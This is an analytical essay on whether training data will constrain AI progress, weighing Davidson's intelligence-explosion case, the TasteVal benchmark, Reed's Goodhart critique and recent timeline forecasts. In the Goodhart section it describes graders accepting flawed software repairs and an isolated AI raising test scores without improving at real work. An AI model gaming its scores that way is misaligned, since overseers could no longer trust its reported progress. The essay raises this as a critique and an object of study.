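A developer can better estimate the effect of training data by removing some of it and leaving the rest of the training alone. Moonshot did roughly this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. To limit misuse, it removed material on cyberattacks, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The previous model had scored 33%.

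The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, so the material was useful. But the model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with 57.5 when the material was included. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as general programming skill, since finding a weakness in a program requires much the same understanding as repairing it.

One model and one test can't establish how often this happens. Moonshot's filter may have missed some of the material, and a harder test might have shown a larger loss. Hacking is also closely related to programming, for which training data is unusually plentiful. A founder told Barber and Denain that practice in mathematics carries over less well to other work. If the training data covers no closely related skill, as with judging how hard to grip a wet glass, removing the direct experience could leave a model with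 very little ability.

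## Would automated AI research remove the data constraint?

A robot might learn to hold a wet glass from a few hours of practice if its learning algorithm were as efficient as a person's. Nobody has found such an algorithm, but AI systems that do AI research might. Tom Davidson makes this case in the September 2026 Forethought analysis that separates data quantity, quality and coverage. He expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the number of chips stays about the same. He thinks AI could then learn most jobs from no more data than people need.

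### Shortages before, during and after the explosion

Davidson considers each kind of data in each phase:

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching automated AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs | Already reduces them too | Plenty of code, but few examples of good research judgement |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a serious problem | Harder to raise above the level of the best human experts | New techniques arrive without human writing about them |
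| Spread through the economy | – | – | Companies start without data on most jobs, but AI learns them quickly |

The first phase ends when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Davidson thinks data could delay this phase significantly, but he says the least about it. If practice on one task still helps little with others, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of AI research. His conclusion that data won't stop the explosion applies only once AI can do the research.

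He doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter during the explosion. Forecasts of the explosion extrapolate improvements that let developers reach the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in every experiment. He worries more about compute. Some inventions help mainly in larger training runs, so algorithmic progress might be half as fast with a fixed number of chips, and he thinks this could plausibly block the explosion.

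### How well models choose experiments

"Research taste" is the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret results. Few written records teach it, and experts often disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of research proposals and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If models needed many written examples of this skill, they should be improving at it slowly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of the skill with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training text. The tested model describes experiments in words, and a second model, the same in every run, codes and runs them. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.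 If the best human attempt needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multipliers had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both trends can hold because the last small improvement in a run can take many hours of computing. A model that finds it sooner saves a lot of compute without getting a much better final result.

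A model that checked 540 of the submissions against published research found none with a newly invented component. The experts' submissions had none either, so the models did no worse than the experts by this measure. Most of the experts combined known techniques, and 8% of their submissions modified a known technique.

On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Experts might also have done worse on this version, but none attempted it. In another test, models read descriptions of experiments from the earlier runs and predicted their scores. The models have closed half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend would not close 90% of it until October 2030.

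*TasteVal* is good evidence that models can learn to run experiments despite the lack of written records, at least when they usually get a clear score within ten minutes. It doesn't test whether they can choose a problem worth working on, and it may take years to find out whether such a choice was right.

### When no expert can supply better data

Developers have raised the quality of training data mainly by drawing on skills people already have. They filter out poor text, build environments from software that people wrote, and pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

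Once a model is better than the bankers, their examples can no longer improve it. The developer then has to produce better examples than any person has made. One method is to let the model think about a problem for a long time, train it to give the improved answer directly, and repeat this with the new model. Another is to set problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions a program can check. Both methods use compute that researchers also need for experiments, so Davidson expects progress to slow when models pass the best experts.

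He doesn't expect it to stop, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. The recent proofs of long-open mathematical problems support his view for fields where answers can be checked reliably. Part of the work may get easier, because automated researchers could test many improvements to text collections by training models on different versions, as Ryan Greenblatt points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast article on Patel and Han's experiment. But better filtering can't produce a skill that is missing from all of the text.

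### New techniques that nobody has written about

Davidson's second slowing effect is that models would have little training data about techniques that AI invents. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, it can write a few papers about it, but a model that needs many varied examples won't learn the technique well from those. An AI that matches human researchers at using familiar methods could therefore do worse than them with methods that AI invented.

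Davidson calls this extra burden a "paradigm tax". Companies could deal with it by generating many varied examples, having models practise the technique, or finding ways for them to learn from less data. They could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but would then lose the benefits. The tax may be small for simple inventions, since leading models can already use new software after reading its instructions once. Knowing which experiments to try with a new kind of network probably takes more experience.

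### Slower steps can still accelerate

In Davidson's example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made each step 50% longer, the steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months, for a total of 7.5 months instead of 5. The second step would still take a quarter as long as the first.

The arithmetic is right, and in this example progress would still accelerate unless the second step took at least six times its original length. The conclusion is less secure if progress would have accelerated only slightly. Suppose the steps would have taken 4 months and 3.5 months. If the first step again becomes 50% longer, progress stops accelerating once the second becomes just over 70% longer.

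Davidson assumes that the handicap stays about the same, because neither step can draw on human expertise. It could grow if each invention depends on earlier ones that also lack human explanations, or if answers become harder to check. It could also shrink, since AI should get better at making training data and learning from it. Thousands of AI copies can also practise a new technique at once, before any person has had time to build up years of experience with it.

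He also considers a version in which data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches expert level. Current trends would then already include the slowdown, which would end once models passed that level. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. Data has already approached expert level in many fields, and he thinks software progress there may not have slowed, which would suggest the effect is small. Nobody has measured either effect directly.

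A more basic objection, from a reader of the Forethought newsletter, is that researchers have to keep updating their judgement from a few new results as the field changes. If that requires human sample efficiency, AI would need the efficient algorithm before the explosion could begin. Davidson thinks AI can match human researchers without that algorithm, by being faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable. The *TasteVal* results support his view so far, but *TasteVal* tested experts and models on problems that existing techniques can handle.

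### From computer tasks to physical ones

For the last phase, Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm trained networks for both games. The transformer was designed for language and also works for images, sound and robot control. He therefore expects an efficient algorithm developed on computer tasks to work in factories and sales offices too.

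Both examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but Davidson's argument requires one that can also learn the field from little data. AlphaZero needed millions of games and exact rules. Transformers still need large amounts of data in each field, and robotics doesn't have it. EfficientZero V2 comes closer, and Davidson mentions the original EfficientZero as a promising approach. But V2's efficiency didn't carry over even between two old video games, from Breakout to Freeway.

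The human brain is a better example, because it evolved for life on the savanna yet can also learn string theory. But it evolved by dealing with physical objects and other people, and only later turned to abstract problems. An algorithm developed in a data centre would have to go the other way, from abstract problems to physical objects and people.

Davidson's stronger argument is that companies can test whether an algorithm learns unfamiliar tasks quickly, which evolution couldn't. They could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and awkward government computer systems. If it failed, they could change it and try again. Success on such different tasks would be impressive evidence, but it wouldn't show that the algorithm can learn from touch, and testing that on real robots is slow.

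Davidson himself is unsure whether training from scratch will become as efficient as human learning. He also hopes for gains from synthetic data, entirely new kinds of algorithm, and better in-context learning. He thinks better in-context learning would probably require a model to retain its own internal states as well as words.

### The Goodhart singularity

The opposing case is that AI needs experience it can't get inside a data centre. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that most work leaves behind descriptions and advice instead of a record of how people did it. Training on such text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Programming is an exception because the code is the work itself. In other jobs, he argues, even an enormous gain in sample efficiency is useless if there is no data to learn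 from.

He doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, because AI researchers can't judge a simulation of work they don't yet understand. In one popular test, for example, human maintainers would reject almost half of the software repairs that automatic graders accept. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, so an isolated AI could keep raising its test scores without getting better at the real work.

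Reed, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, adds that nobody fully knows what customers will prefer until they choose, so some of the data doesn't exist before a product goes on sale. Herbie Bradley, whom Davidson credits with the distinction between quantity, quality and coverage, has made similar arguments. He rejects the idea that an AI laboratory could reach superintelligence without outside help. He also suggests that the work people need done will change as AI takes over some of it, so earlier recordings may go out of date.

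Reed is right that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world. But a new salesperson also starts with no record of the customers and becomes useful within months. A system that learned as efficiently might become useful just as quickly, and it could share what it learned with every copy of itself. The delay would then depend on how quickly its actions produce results it can learn from.

His view that models acquire skills mostly one at a time seems too strong, since Moonshot's model gained most of its hacking ability without material on cyberattacks. His doubt about learning algorithms is harder to answer. Researchers need varied problems to tell whether one algorithm learns better than another, and he thinks only the real economy can supply those problems. Davidson thinks computer tasks are varied enough for most of this work. Only trials in unfamiliar physical and commercial jobs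 could settle the question.

### Recording 1,000 workers for four months

Davidson accepts that AI would still need real data for each job. He suggests that 1,000 people in each one could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months:

1,000 people × 4/12 of a year ≈ 333 years

This is correct if a year means a working year. At 2,000 hours a year, the total is about 667,000 hours, or 76 years of continuous recording. That much data for one job would be two-thirds the size of NVIDIA's collection of recordings of people at work. It would be more than enough for a system that learned like a person, but current robots still struggle with open-ended work even after training on more data.

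Three hundred years of parallel recordings also differ from a long career because no recording would follow a person for more than four months. None would show how a teacher's whole school year went or whether a decision early in a two-year project was a mistake. Recording people at different stages would cover the whole project, but it wouldn't show how each person's earlier choices turned out.

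Paying 1,000 people $100,000 a year for four months would cost about $33 million, or $33 billion for a thousand different jobs. Employers would be paying most of that anyway, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Davidson's estimate of four months is based on the assumption that the whole world cooperates. He expects skills specific to one person's role to take longer, because the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

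### Companies that refuse to share

Many companies won't want to share their data, because it gives them an advantage that an AI trained on it could pass to competitors. AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

Davidson first answers that an AI company could pay more than the data's owner would ever earn from keeping it, since AI could use the data across the whole economy. But he gives an example in which this fails. Three sandwich companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it is now the scarce supplier. The two sellers are then worse off than before. A deal with all three is also unstable, because at least one company gets $3 or less and could earn $4 by refusing to sell.

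The result depends on how much the last company can demand. If holding out earned it only $2, each company could accept $2.50, and the AI company would keep the remaining $1.50. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is, and says some chief executives may refuse because they want to keep running their businesses.

He has more confidence in exclusive deals, in which an AI trained on one company's data works only for that company. The company would keep its advantage, but the AI would learn more slowly than it would from many companies' data. Such deals could fail if the company didn't trust the supplier, employees resisted being replaced or the law restricted the use of customer records. Davidson expects competition to overcome most resistance, because companies without AI would lose business to those that adopt it. He guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries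 within a year of the explosion. This argument is weaker for hospitals, government offices and monopolies, which are less likely to lose customers.

An AI company could avoid negotiating by starting its own businesses and recording the work. Reed thinks this may happen, one industry at a time. The company would get the data only as fast as it could hire workers and build factories.

### Data in the forecasts of November 2026

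The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects much faster progress than it did in the summer. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028. Their main new evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

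The forecasting methods that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) summarize in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* have no separate term for training data. Several extend recent trends in research taste, in how much AI speeds up researchers' work, or in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI can do. The group's main model measures progress in effective compute, which treats better software as extra computing power. They considered using time horizons, programmers' speed-up or revenue to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding. Data enters these forecasts indirectly, because past trends include the benefit of the data companies bought or made. Extending the trends assumes that companies will keep finding enough data.

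That assumption is reasonable for AI research, which AI companies can observe in their own offices. When Jaffe and Sherburn put *TasteVal*'s rate of improvement into the group's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. To get this result, they had to assume that the parts of research taste they hadn't measured, such as choosing problems, improve equally fast.

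The assumption is weaker for the step from AI research to every other kind of expert work. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the group models this step as just another milestone. People who expect slower progress often think a lack of data from other fields will delay this step, and METR's report on Anthropic can't show whether they are right. Tadepalli finds this plausible for loosely defined tasks but hasn't reached a firm view.

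Patel has changed his mind about the timing. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he asked whether systems without human sample efficiency could solve the research problems that keep them from learning as humans do. By November he had concluded that they probably could. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

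Others remain doubtful. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to make engineering and experiments much easier without fundamentally changing the models. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Mechanize gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be a notable advance in the kind of work where experience has been hardest to get.
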